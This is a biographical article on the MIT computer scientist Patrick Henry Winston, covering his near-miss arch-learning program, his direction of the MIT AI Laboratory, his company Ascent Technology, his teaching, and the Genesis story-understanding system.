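# Patrick Henry Winston: his career in artificial intelligence and his views on it

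## Study with Marvin Minsky and research on learning from examples, 1961–1986

Patrick Henry Winston (1943–2019) was an American computer scientist who spent his entire career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997, wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), and in his later years led the work on Genesis, a system that understands simple stories. He studied machines largely to understand people. "My principal interest is in figuring out what's going on inside our heads," he said in a 2011 interview, quoted in MIT News's *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies* (2019). He became known for the program described in his 1970 doctoral thesis, which learned what an arch is from a handful of examples.

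Winston came to MIT from Illinois as an undergraduate in 1961 and earned a bachelor's degree in 1965 and a master's in 1967, both in electrical engineering. As a young graduate student he did not know what he wanted to do, and his father had begun to mention law school. Then he went to a lecture by Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky talked with such joy about the field, and such pride in his students' work, that Winston told a friend on the way out, "I want to do what he does." Winston told this story at an MIT event in February 2019, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Patrick Winston ’65, SM ’67, PhD ’70* (2019). Minsky became his thesis adviser.

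### Symbols and weights

Minsky worked closely with the mathematician Seymour Papert, and the two set out the laboratory's aims in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a year after Winston finished his doctorate. They wanted a general theory of intelligence that they could test by building things. They thought anyone with a serious theory of vision, for example, should be able to use it to make a machine that sees. ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, provided part of the money. Much of the work took place in two miniature worlds, toy blocks and children's stories, which Minsky and Papert thought suited the study of common sense better than the puzzles, games and theorems on which early AI researchers had concentrated.

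Their main idea was that thinking works on descriptions of things. A 1964 program by Thomas Evans illustrated this by solving picture puzzles from IQ tests, in which A is to B as C is to one of several candidates. The program described figure A, worked out how that description had to change to fit figure B, applied the same change to the description of C, and looked for the candidate that matched the result. On standard tests it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. Work of this kind is now called symbolic AI, in which a program represents knowledge as explicit symbols, relations and rules that a person can read.

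The alternative was to store knowledge as numbers. A perceptron, the simple neural network of the time, adds up weighted evidence from many small features, and training adjusts the weights a little after each example. Minsky and Papert had written a critical book about these machines, and in the 1971 report they repeated two of their objections. The first was that perceptrons are limited in what they can represent. Someone could build one that learned to recognize squares, or one that learned circles, but the same machine would probably fail on "circles or squares", and it could not express "a circle inside a square". The second was that no single weight in a trained perceptron means anything alone, so the other parts of a larger program can't reason with what the perceptron has learned.

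Networks with more layers might have helped, but Minsky and Papert suspected that no method of small successive adjustments could train them. They were wrong, because deep learning uses such adjustments to train many-layered networks on large amounts of data, and today's leading AI systems depend on it. The complaint about unreadable weights has held up better, since researchers still struggle to say what the numbers inside a large network mean.

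### How the thesis program worked

Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970) applied the symbolic approach to learning, where it had achieved the least. Minsky and Papert admitted that earlier attempts at learning programs had produced poor results, and that their own laboratory had mostly avoided such experiments.

The program began with a scene of toy blocks. SEE, an earlier program by Adolfo Guzman, worked out which regions of the picture belonged to the same solid body. Winston's program then identified relations among the bodies, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching, and recorded the result as a structural description, a network with nodes for objects and labelled links for relations. Because the links record only relative position, two arches that look quite different can produce the same network.

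Next came comparison. Given a new scene and a stored description, the program decided which nodes in one network corresponded to which nodes in the other. It then built a third network with one node for each matched pair, and attached a note wherever the two disagreed, for instance where one had a brick and the other a wedge. This record of differences had the same format as the original descriptions, so the program could compare differences with each other too. That gave Winston a way to do Evans's puzzles with the same machinery. Write D[A:B] for the network of differences between A and B. To complete "A is to B as C is to X", the program computes

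D[ D[A:B] : D[C:X] ]

for every candidate X and picks the one that leaves the simplest remainder.

To learn a concept, the program used the differences to revise its current description, which Winston called the model. Porter (1983) summarized the procedure as a loop in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*. The first positive example becomes the model. The teacher then presents another scene and says whether it belongs to the concept. The program matches the scene to the model, finds the differences and changes the model to account for them. The loop repeats until the teacher is satisfied.

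### The arch

Winston taught this example to MIT students for decades. In *Lecture 15* of his introductory AI course, recorded in 2010, he explained that the names of the update rules below come from Ryszard Michalski, a machine learning researcher at the University of Illinois.

The teacher first shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them and says that this is an arch. The program stores the network but cannot yet determine which parts matter. The top block is a brick, it is white, and the uprights stand apart. Any of these facts could be essential or irrelevant.

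The second scene has the same three blocks, but the top one no longer rests on the others. The teacher says this is not an arch. Winston called such a case a near miss, meaning a counterexample that falls outside the concept because of one difference, or very few. Here only support is missing. (Two links have vanished, one for each upright, but they are of the same kind.) The program attributes the failure to the missing support and changes "supports" in the model to "must support". Michalski called this rule *require link*.

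In the third scene, the top is back in place, but the uprights are pushed together. The teacher again says that it is not an arch. This time the scene has a pair of "touches" links between the uprights that the model lacks, so the program applies the *forbid link* rule and adds "must not touch" to the model.

Then the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and says that it counts as an arch. To loosen its model, the program looks up brick and wedge in a hierarchy of categories that Winston had supplied, and moves up to a class that covers both. This rule is called *climb tree*. Accounts differ on how far the program climbed. Minsky and Papert wrote that it chose the smallest existing class containing both shapes, which was "prism", and that a pyramid on top would then have forced it up to "object". Forty years later, Winston remembered the program generalizing less,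 only to "brick or wedge".

Two further rules deal with properties such as colour. If the teacher shows an arch with a red top, the program uses the *extend set* rule to allow white or red. If the teacher then shows an arch with a blue top, and the program's world has only those three colours, it uses the *drop link* rule to allow any colour.

Near misses always make the model more specific, so that fewer things match it, while positive examples always make it more general. Minsky and Papert presented the near misses in the opposite order, starting with the touching uprights, and the program reached the same description of an arch, a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. They pointed out that this is not quite what an adult means by an arch, because the description does not include a passage through the middle.

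Once the program had learned a concept, it could use it to describe new scenes. After learning about arches, for example, it could describe a pile of nine blocks in terms of arches, where before it would have produced a hopelessly confusing set of relations.

The program could also generalize too far. In another experiment, Winston taught it "column" by showing it a stack of three blocks and then a stack of four. The program looked for the smallest class containing both three and four. The only one it had was "integer", so it generalized the definition to allow any number of blocks. That answer is sensible, but Minsky and Papert conceded that it might look rash on so little evidence. A program with a concept of "small integer" would have produced a different definition from the same scenes.

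### What the program needed from its teacher

"It takes a good teacher," Minsky said in a film of the time, but he added that the machine could then learn very fast. What the program learned depended on the examples the teacher chose, their order, and what it already knew. Minsky and Papert said that examples in the wrong order could send it irreparably off the track. They defended it by arguing that children are no different, and that no teacher can expect a lesson to work without some insight into what is going on in the pupil's mind. They also imagined a child learning without a teacher by trying to build an obstacle for a toy car. The child would find that uprights that touch leave no room for the car, and that an arch with a new kind of top still works. But they admitted that a child alone would be unlikely to get good results after only four tries.

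Porter found a deeper difficulty in the counterexamples. Suppose the top block lies on the ground and the uprights also touch. The teacher says that this is not an arch, but the program cannot tell which fault rules it out. Even when there is only one difference, the hierarchy of categories may offer several ways to tighten the model. Positive examples cause much less trouble, because the program can loosen every mismatched relation by the smallest possible step. Winston dealt with the difficulty by accepting only near misses as counterexamples. If a later example exposed a wrong guess, the program could go back and try another revision. It also ranked differences in support and contact above differences in colour.

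Matching the networks was also difficult. Finding one network inside another is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the networks. The labels on the links ruled out many pairings, and the toy scenes were small, which made matching easier. Beyond that, Porter wrote, Winston expected the teacher to make the right pairing obvious by showing examples that differed little from the model.

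Later researchers reduced this dependence. Michalski's method takes all the examples at once. It starts from one positive example, the seed, and searches for changes that make its description cover more of the positive examples and fewer of the negative ones. At each stage it keeps only a few promising candidates. Michalski used the method to diagnose soybean diseases, and according to Winston, its descriptions were better than those in the plant pathology books. At MIT, Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects*, heavily modified one of Winston's later programs to learn the shapes of objects from positive examples alone. The modified program could also learn "either this or that" concepts.

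Winston did not think that such methods made his own obsolete. He told his students that a computer with plenty of memory can process a whole batch of examples, and that this may be the better way to handle the stock market or crop diseases. People can hold only a few examples in mind, so a method that takes them one at a time from a helpful teacher is a better model of human learning. This is a fair reply from someone who studied the mind, but it would not help an engineer who has a million unsorted examples and nobody to arrange them.

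### A few examples or thousands

In the same lecture Winston contrasted the arch program, which learned something definite from every example, with neural networks and other methods that take thousands of samples and learn only a tiny bit, if anything, from each. The contrast is real, but his program started with much more built in. It had built-in concepts of support and contact and a hierarchy of shapes, and it worked on clean scenes with correct labels. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that their learning programs came with many built-in "innate ideas". A neural network starts with far less, and much of its training goes into finding useful features. The arch program shows how much one example can teach a learner that already has the right vocabulary, but Winston's thesis left mostly open where that vocabulary comes from.

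On the day Winston defended his thesis, Minsky shook his hand and said "Congratulations, Professor", according to *A Personal Tribute to Patrick Henry Winston*, written by a student Winston mentored late in life. Winston joined the MIT faculty the same year. In 1973 he received the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence give to outstanding young scientists. He was the second winner, after Terry Winograd in 1971 (IJCAI, 2024).

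### Analogies, precedents and exceptions

Over the next decade and a half, Winston applied the central operation of his thesis, matching one description to another, to situations instead of blocks. In *Learning by Creating and Justifying Transfer Frames* (1977), he considered how a student interprets a remark such as "Robbie is like a fox". The student has to decide which facts about foxes apply to Robbie, and Winston's program computed a filter that let only some of them through.

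*Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* (Winston, 1979) took on larger cases, such as using knowledge of water pipes to learn Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance in a circuit, or using *Macbeth* to answer questions about *Hamlet*. In both cases the program had to match the parts of two situations and then carry knowledge from one to the other. It used causal relations as a guide, since a fact that causes something in the old situation is more likely to matter in the new one than a fact that is merely true.

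In Winston's *Learning New Principles from Precedents and Exercises* (1982), a teacher gives the program a story as a precedent and an exercise about a new situation. The program solves the exercise by following the causal links in the precedent, then stores its reasoning as a general if-then rule.

Winston, Katz and colleagues (1983) returned to learning about objects in *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*. Cups vary a great deal in appearance, but their purpose is easy to state. A cup must stand steadily, hold liquid and be light enough to lift. Precedents connect each purpose to a visible feature. A brick is steady because it has a flat bottom, and a bowl holds liquid because it has a hollow that faces upward. The program uses such precedents to explain why a particular object can serve as a cup, and the features in the explanation become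 its description of what cups look like. Colour plays no part in the explanation, so the description omits it. The thesis program had needed further examples from the teacher to learn that colour was irrelevant to an arch. Ellman (1987) included Winston's analogy program in a survey of explanation-based learning, a group of methods that generalize from an example by first explaining it.

Near misses returned in a different form. A rule drawn from one precedent will sometimes fail, and in *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors*, a paper of the early 1980s, Winston combined near misses with precedents and with the idea of a censor, a piece of knowledge that stops a rule from firing where it should not. With Michalski he then turned exceptions into a system of logic. Michalski and Winston (1985), in *Variable Precision Logic*, wrote rules of the form

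if A then B unless C

where B usually follows from A and the exception C is rare. If something is a bird then it flies, unless it is a penguin. Given A, exactly one of B and C holds, so a confirmed exception reverses the conclusion. A program in a hurry can ignore C and answer at once. With more time it checks the exception, and either becomes more confident in its first answer or withdraws it. Each rule carries two numbers to express this, one for how certain the conclusion is when nobody has checked C, and one for how certain it is once C is known to be false. The tribute by Winston's student traces the idea to Minsky, who had argued that much of what people know is knowledge of what to avoid. The journal version, *Variable precision logic*, appeared in 1986.

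Kenneth Forbus arrived at the laboratory as a freshman in 1973 and became a leading researcher on analogy. In *Patrick Henry Winston* (2020), written with Finlayson after Winston's death, he called the thesis and the work that followed it landmarks in research on analogy. He credited Winston as the first to explore several methods of analogical matching and the first to have a program build its own representations from simplified English. He thought near misses matter for analogical learning and for active learning, which studies how to choose the examples from which a machine will learn most.

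Nobody can run the original program today because Winston's thesis code was lost. Disk space was scarce at the laboratory, so a program called the Grim File Reaper deleted files that no one had used for some time. Users expected to recover them from backup tapes, but tape was expensive, and the laboratory recorded over the tapes.

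## Running the MIT AI Laboratory, leading AAAI, founding a company and teaching

In 1972, two years after finishing his doctorate, Winston became director of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He was still an assistant professor, and he looked so young that he sometimes told visitors he was a graduate student or his own secretary. Forbus and Finlayson write that when some students came to see the director, Winston pretended that he was also waiting for Professor Winston and agreed with their complaints about him.

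### How an assistant professor became director

Winston liked to joke about his appointment. According to MIT Technology Review, he told an MIT audience in 2019 that some people said he had staged a coup d'état, while others said he "was tricked into it." Minsky's recollections are closer to the second account.

The laboratory was new. Its members had split off in 1970 from Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, and in 1971 the provost, Jerome Wiesner, introduced Minsky and Papert as its co-directors. Neither much liked administration. Minsky said in an interview that he had never liked making management decisions and preferred to share the job with someone who thought as he did, so that he could go home and leave a hard decision to his partner. His first partner was John McCarthy, who left for Stanford, and his second was Papert. In *The great benefit of having a co-director*, part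 of an interview filmed in 2011, Minsky recalled asking Winston to be co-director when Papert turned to computing for children. In another part, Web of Stories' *Collaborations in my career*, he said that after a while he let Winston become "the main runner of the laboratory".

The handover seems to have been gradual. Minsky and Papert still wrote the laboratory's funding request in June 1973, *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, and Forbus, who arrived that fall, remembered that Winston had only just taken over.

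Some biographical sketches wrongly say that Minsky left to help found the MIT Media Lab, which opened in 1985, thirteen years after Winston became director. Minsky did join the Media Lab when it opened, which may explain the error.

Forbus thought that Winston carried an unusual burden for an assistant professor and carried it well. He also thought the laboratory ran more smoothly under Winston than it had under Minsky and Papert, and remained an exciting place to work. Forbus had not worked there in their time, so he can't have seen the improvement himself, but he saw the next decade firsthand.

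### Money from DARPA

In 1971 the laboratory's three funders were ARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation. By the time Forbus was a graduate student, it ran on what he called DARPA umbrella funding. Under this arrangement the agency gave a laboratory one large sum for a broad program of research, and the director decided how to divide it. A student with a new idea did not need to win a separate grant, but the laboratory depended heavily on DARPA and on the director's ability to keep the agency satisfied.

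Forbus, who worked on two of Winston's proposals as a graduate student, called him a master at writing them and said that what he learned had been invaluable throughout his own career. Berthold Horn, a computer vision researcher who earned his doctorate at MIT in the same year as Winston, told MIT Technology Review that Winston understood that "creativity can't be straitjacketed", and so gave researchers a lot of freedom. But he could also bring in the umbrella contracts and explain to the government how the separate projects fitted together and could benefit the country.

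That explanation became harder to give because DARPA's attitude to AI kept changing. Minsky (1989), in an oral history interview, described how it varied from one director to the next. A chronology in *AI winter* dates DARPA's first cutbacks in academic AI research to 1973–74, when Winston was still new to the job. Under George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, the agency took a narrower view of its duty to serve the military, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*.

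DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative brought money back to AI in the 1980s, along with renewed demand for military results. Its showpieces included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system. The initiative began as a broad effort to advance AI-related technologies. After about 1990, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the government folded it into a program for supercomputers and networks that had little to do with machine intelligence.

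Winston talked about these changes with the historian Arthur Norberg in the spring of 1990. In *Oral history interview with Patrick H. Winston*, he discussed how DARPA's support had changed over time and how it had influenced the design of projects. Horn's memory of great freedom is compatible with that influence, because a director can let people choose their own problems and still favour the projects that are easiest to defend in the next proposal.

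### What the laboratory worked on

Much of the research under Winston concerned machine vision, machine learning and robotics. Horn described the common aim as an "embodied intelligence", a system that deals with the physical world. Such a system needed perception at one end, robot arms and hands at the other, and some kind of thinking machine in between. Winston's thesis program was a small example of the thinking part, because it reasoned about blocks that another program had picked out of a picture.

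The vision work attracted people from outside computer science, such as David Marr, who had come from brain research. Forbus's first job at the laboratory was a project with Marr that was a step towards the "primal sketch", Marr's theory of how a visual system might begin by turning raw patterns of light into a description of edges and other simple features. Winston edited a collection of the laboratory's research, *The Psychology of Computer Vision*.

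Several of the laboratory's results found uses elsewhere. Marc Raibert, who worked on robots at the laboratory, founded the robotics company Boston Dynamics in 1992, and some of the laboratory's research contributed to Apple's assistant Siri. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline* also credits the laboratory with Sea Squirt, a three-foot self-steering underwater robot from 1988 that took part in naval experiments. Winston gave a talk on such applications in the 1990s, while he was still director. The abstract of his *The Thinking Machine* mentions airport management and enhanced images for surgeons as technology already in use. He expected the laboratory's newer ideas to lead to rationally designed drugs, miniature displays that add to what the wearer sees, and systems that connect Web users with the knowledge they are looking for.

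It is hard to say how much credit Winston deserves for this. Others built the robots and the surgical displays, while he found the money, held the laboratory together for 25 years and left its researchers free to work on things he would not have chosen himself.

Winston left researchers free to pursue approaches unlike his own. In 1997 he handed the directorship to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for arguing that a robot could act intelligently without a central store of symbolic descriptions. Brooks's robots reacted to their sensors through layers of simple behaviours. This was nearly the opposite of the approach in Winston's thesis, and Brooks had developed it at the laboratory while Winston was in charge.

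On July 1, 2003, MIT merged the laboratory with the Laboratory for Computer Science to form the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), with Brooks as director. The date was the fortieth anniversary of Project MAC, from which both laboratories had grown. MIT CSAIL's *LCS and AI Labs Merge* records that Brooks and Robert Fano, the founding director of Project MAC, cut a birthday cake at a joint party the week before. The merger reunited two groups that had separated in 1970, partly because the AI researchers wanted their own money and computers.

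### President of AAAI during the boom

Winston was president of AAAI, then called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, from 1985 to 1987. These were the last good years of a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying many if-then rules. Engineers usually compiled the rules by interviewing human experts. Many companies also bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Members of the MIT laboratory had developed the first Lisp machines in the 1970s.

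The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, the year Winston's term ended. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. *AI winter* counts 1987 to 1993 as the second of the field's two major winters, periods when disappointment followed inflated expectations and funders withdrew. The first, from 1974 to 1980, had also fallen within Winston's time as director. He had therefore run a laboratory through two cycles of enthusiasm and funding cuts long before he made the remarks on AI hype that people quoted late in his life.

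### Ascent Technology

In 1986, midway through his term at AAAI, Winston and other members of the laboratory founded Ascent Technology, which sold airports and airlines software for deciding where aircraft should park and which employees should work when.

These problems are simple to state but very hard to solve well. Suppose an airport has 20 gates and expects 40 flights. If any flight could use any gate, there would be 20 to the power of 40 possible plans, or about 10 to the power of 52, far too many for a computer to check one by one. Most of them are useless, because two aircraft can't occupy a gate at the same time and a large aircraft doesn't fit at a small gate. Some usable plans make passengers walk further or leave crews idle. If a storm delays six flights, the staff need a new plan within minutes.

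Ascent's programs search for good plans under such constraints. According to Ascent Technology, its product for airports proposes allocations that balance the needs of the airport, the airlines and the passengers, and detects situations that could disrupt the schedule. Related programs handle the workforce. One estimates the coming workload, another divides it into work periods, a third builds the schedules, and others track attendance or let employees bid for and trade shifts.

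The company wrote its software in Lisp. In a customer story by Franz Inc., Fleming, a representative of Ascent, called the language a competitive advantage and said that good planning of where aircraft go after landing could save one client hundreds of thousands of dollars a week in fuel and wear. Franz sells Lisp systems and Ascent sells planning software, so both had reason to choose an impressive figure. The saving is plausible for a large airline, but the story includes no comparison with what the client did before.

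The AI in these products is very different from Winston's research on learning and analogy. Ascent Technology (2023) lists mathematical optimization and operations research, the study of how to use limited resources efficiently, alongside artificial intelligence among its staff's areas of expertise. Airports do not much care which of these methods is used to produce a plan, and this may have helped the company. It sold a solution to a specific and costly problem, while many of its contemporaries sold general tools for building expert systems and left customers to find uses for them.

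Ascent Technology survived the AI winter and continued after Winston's death. In 2026, forty years after its founding, it was still in business and offered its planning software as a cloud service. The software now also plans security checkpoints, handles diverted flights and calculates what airlines owe for using ground facilities. When a schedule breaks down, it recommends ways to recover, and people oversee the decisions.

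### Course 6.034 and the textbook

Winston liked teaching best of all his academic activities. For decades he taught 6.034, MIT's introductory course in artificial intelligence. When Forbus took it in 1973, most students had no regular access to a computer, so they did their programming assignments on paper, working through what a program would do. The take-home exams lasted several days, and Forbus remembered them as brutal.

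One exam question asked students to try to write MathEQ, a procedure that would report whether any two mathematical expressions were equivalent, and then to explain why it was "something that you don't want". Writing it would have meant solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs. The staff advised students not to spend too long on the attempt. Afterwards there was beer and a practical joke. The exam had five questions, each with its own answer box, and Winston and his assistants set out a sixth box full of scrap paper to frighten whoever came in next.

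Winston's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* grew up with the course. He revised it twice, and the changes follow the field:

| Edition | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Included a section on programming in Lisp |
| 1984 | Dropped the Lisp section and added chapters on logic and learning |
| 1992 | Added a larger section on learning, including neural networks, and took account of much faster computers |

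The Lisp material moved to a separate book, *LISP*, which Winston wrote with Horn and first published in 1981. Its second edition, published in 1984, supplied working code for the ideas in the new edition of the textbook. In the textbook, Winston described procedures in a mixture of English and programming notation, which made them readable for psychologists, linguists and philosophers as well as engineers. Doris Appleby, who reviewed the second and third editions, felt that he had chosen to popularize the field and had produced something closer to a general survey. The textbook was also among the first Western AI textbooks to appear in Chinese, in the early 1980s.

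Winston's teaching went beyond symbolic methods. He included neural networks in the 1992 edition, two decades before deep learning took over the field, and he took care to teach other numerical methods well. In *Professor Patrick Winston dies at 76* (2019), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, his co-lecturer Kimberle Koile remembered him spending hours with her at a blackboard on support vector machines. This statistical method separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. He explained the principles and then how to teach them, including when to use coloured chalk.

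In a second course, 6.803, students analyzed important papers on understanding human intelligence in computational terms. Winston often began or ended a class with a short story and some advice drawn from it. He rehearsed his lectures in the lecture hall. About three weeks after a knee operation, he was back teaching on a scooter, against his doctor's orders. When Horn began to teach, he asked Winston for advice and learned from him to "tell lies", which meant starting with a simplified, wrong story and then replacing it with better and better versions. Winston compared this to the history of theories of gravity, in which Newton improved on earlier ideas and Einstein improved on Newton.

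Most of these accounts come from friends and former students soon after his death, when they were unlikely to criticize him. But MIT had recognized his teaching long before. According to MIT News, he won the Baker Award and teaching prizes from the Graduate Student Council and the honour society Eta Kappa Nu. In 2011 MIT named him a MacVicar Faculty Fellow. A student said at the time that he had learned the name of every student in his 6.034 class, which had nearly 150.

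The recorded lectures reached people who had never been to MIT. In *A Personal Tribute to Patrick Henry Winston*, a student recalls that he had given up on medical school and was looking online for mathematics lectures, to prepare for graduate study in neural computing, when he found two of Winston's. He felt afterwards that he understood all of probability theory. In April 2016 he wrote to Winston, apologizing for the intrusion. Winston replied 14 minutes later and began by telling him never to apologize. The student went on to study computer science.

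### "How to Speak"

Winston gave a lecture called "How to Speak" each January for nearly four decades. He advised speakers to give the audience a numbered outline, so that people who lose track can find their place again. He advised against thanking the audience at the end, because this suggests that people stayed only as a favour. He thought it was better to end with a joke, since it would make people think they had enjoyed themselves all along.

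He also told speakers to make every important point three times, and he had a calculation to support this. Suppose that 20% of the audience is not paying attention at any given moment. The chance that a particular person misses all three statements of a point is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

In a hall of 500 people, 100 would miss the point the first time, 20 would miss it twice, and only 4 would miss it altogether.

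The multiplication is correct only if the three lapses are independent, so that someone who was daydreaming the first time is no more likely than anyone else to be daydreaming the second time. That is unlikely in a real audience, where some people are tired or have a laptop open. If a person who has just missed the point has a 50% chance of missing each repetition, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, which is 25 people in the same hall. If the same 100 people sleep through the whole lecture, repetition does not help them. The advice is still sound, since repeating a point can reach new people without losing those who have already heard it. It works better when the speaker spreads the repetitions over the talk, because a lapse of attention is then more likely to end before the next repetition.

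Winston cared about writing as much as speaking. Gerald Sussman, an MIT colleague, said that Winston's comments on his drafts taught him to write "with a punch". According to the tribute, Winston said that most scientific papers are unintelligible, because their authors either do not know what they are doing or only imagine that they are writing clearly. He set out his advice in *Make It Clear: Speak and Write to Persuade and Inform*, which MIT Press published in 2020, the year after his death.

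## Programs that understand stories: the Genesis project, to 2019

For a couple of decades Winston served on a Navy science board that met for two weeks a year in San Diego, and each time he went to the zoo first. He looked at the orangutans and asked himself why he was outside and they were inside. In *Story Understanding*, an August 2015 lecture, he answered that people can tell stories and orangutans can't.

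Winston thought AI should have started from that question. Alan Turing had asked how a computer could reason, and for twenty or thirty years the field concentrated on reasoning. "I think Turing and Minsky were wrong," Winston said in 2017, as Nautilus reported in *The Storytelling Computer* (2019). He forgave them because they were mathematicians, and most mathematicians take reasoning to be the key to intelligence. Winston considered reasoning a by-product of understanding stories. He argued that solving a problem is much like following a recipe, and that following a recipe is a way of understanding a story.

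### The three hypotheses

Winston drew some of his evidence from the study of early humans. The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall argues that for perhaps 100,000 years, people with roughly modern bodies made only simple stone tools and used fire, as the Neanderthals did. Then, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they became capable of symbolic thought. The signs are drilled seashells and, later, the cave paintings at Lascaux. Tattersall thinks the change was sudden and probably began in a small population in southern Africa.

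The linguist Noam Chomsky suggested that the change might have been the ability to combine two concepts into a third without altering either, and to do so without limit. He holds that only humans can do this. Linguists call the operation merge. It joins "ate" to "apples", and then joins the result to "Patrick".

Winston drew two hypotheses from these ideas, which he set out in *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* and refined in *The Right Way* (2012). The inner language hypothesis is that people describe situations and events to themselves in an internal symbolic language, and that no other primate comes close to this ability. The strong story hypothesis is that this language lets people tell, understand and recombine stories, and that these abilities separate human intelligence from that of other primates.

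Winston also relied on what he called the greatest experiment in developmental psychology. A rat watches someone hide food in one corner of a rectangular room, and the experimenter then spins the rat around until it loses its bearings. The rat searches the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally, because the two look the same. If one wall is blue, the rat could tell the corners apart, but it still tries both, as do small children. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that children begin to succeed when they start using the words "left" and "right" in their own descriptions. Adults also succeed, unless they have to repeat a text aloud while someone reads it to them. They then do no better than the rat, although they say they saw the blue wall.

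Spelke concluded that words let people combine different kinds of information, here the shape of the room and the colour of the wall. Winston told his audience that he interpreted the experiment differently. Either way, it supports the inner language hypothesis better than the strong story hypothesis, since nobody in the room needs a story to find the food. Drilled shells don't prove that their makers told stories either. To support the strong story hypothesis, Winston relied mainly on how much of education consists of stories, from fairy tales to the cases that students of law and medicine read.

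Winston's directed perception hypothesis was that people work out much of their commonsense knowledge when they need it, by directing their senses at the world or at an imagined scene. A friend who was helping him install a table saw told him never to wear gloves when using it. Winston was puzzled at first, but then he pictured a glove catching in the blade and understood why. He had never seen or been told about such an accident, so he had learned the rule from a single imagined example.

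### How Genesis reads "Macbeth"

Winston did not think he understood an ability until he could build something that had it, so he and his students built Genesis. He had used plots from Shakespeare since his work on analogy, and "Macbeth" became the group's standard test. Genesis reads a summary of the play in very plain English, with sentences such as "Duncan is Macduff's friend" and "Macbeth murders Duncan".

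Genesis first uses START, a parser that Boris Katz and his students had developed over 25 years, to break each sentence into simple relations between things. It then rearranges these relations into a description of who did what. For "A bird flew to a tree", it records an action (fly), an agent (the bird) and a destination (the tree). WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies categories, so a rule about living things also applies to birds.

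In the second step, Genesis adds what the text leaves out. It uses seven types of if-then rules, which the programmers supply, also in English. The examples here come from the slides of Winston's 2015 lecture, *The Story Understanding Story*, and the explanations follow *The Genesis Enterprise* (Winston and Holmes, 2018), the fullest account of the system.

| Type of rule | Example | What Genesis does with it |
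|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead | Adds the conclusion whenever the conditions hold |
| Explanation | If X angers Y, then Y may kill X | Links two events already in the story, if the second has no known cause |
| Proximity | X becomes king; Y becomes angry | Links two events only if one directly follows the other |
| Abduction | If X kills Y, then X must be insane | Adds a missing cause |
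| Presumption | X can be greedy because X is foolish | Adds a possible cause if the other rules have found none |
| Enablement | X's having a knife enables X's stabbing Y | Adds something that must have been true for the event to happen |
| Censor | If Y becomes dead, Y cannot become unhappy | Blocks a conclusion that another rule would add |

Genesis tries the rules on each new event in roughly this order, and a censor can block an addition. Without a censor, Genesis would conclude that Duncan is unhappy about his own murder, because killing is a kind of harm and harm makes people unhappy. Winston revived the idea of censors from his work of the early 1980s.

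The summary never states that Duncan is dead. Genesis uses the deduction rule to infer this from the statement that Macbeth murders him, because murder is a kind of killing. Other rules build longer chains of inference. Macbeth has harmed Duncan, and anyone who harms a person also harms that person's friends, so he has harmed Macduff too. Harm causes anger, so when Macduff later kills Macbeth and the text gives no reason, the explanation rule connects the killing to Macduff's anger. Winston called the resulting network of stated and inferred events, joined by causal links, an elaboration graph. In the version he published in 2012, 16 rules added 16 inferred elements to 33 explicit ones.

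In the third step, Genesis searches the graph for concept patterns, which are short descriptions of themes. The pattern for revenge requires that X's harming Y leads, through any number of links, to Y's harming X. A Pyrrhic victory requires that the same desire lead both to happiness and to later harm. In "Macbeth" the search finds two chains that begin with the same desire:

- Macbeth wants to be king → he murders Duncan → he becomes king → he becomes happy.
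- Macbeth wants to be king → he murders Duncan → he harms Macduff → he angers Macduff → Macduff kills him.

Together they match the pattern, although the words "Pyrrhic victory" appear nowhere in the text. A search for keywords would miss it.

The group found most of its rules by watching Genesis fail. An early version could not find revenge in "Macbeth" because no chain connected the first harm to the second. The students completed the chain by adding the rule that an angry person may kill. Genesis also found far too many Pyrrhic victories at first, because its pattern counted any later harm, however slight. The group then required that the victor end up incapacitated.

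### What else Genesis could do

The group could get a surprising range of behaviour from the graph and the patterns. *The Genesis Story Understanding and Story Telling System*, a memo Winston wrote in 2014, describes stories of 20 to 100 sentences, and the main demonstrations used only a few of these stories at a time.

Winston's group used Genesis to imitate cultural differences. The psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng had asked American and Chinese graduate students why a student named Lu had shot his adviser, a fellow student and himself. The Chinese students gave more weight to circumstances, such as films that glorify revenge (an average rating of 3.6, against 1.5 from the Americans), and the Americans gave more weight to Lu's personality problems (4.2 against 2.4). Winston and Holmes give the scale as 1 to 4, which can't be right if an average was 4.2, but the direction of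 the difference is clear. Winston's group ran two copies of Genesis side by side with different background knowledge, and jokingly called them Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde. When they read "Macbeth", one attributed Macbeth's death to a situation that called for revenge, while the other concluded that Macduff was insane.

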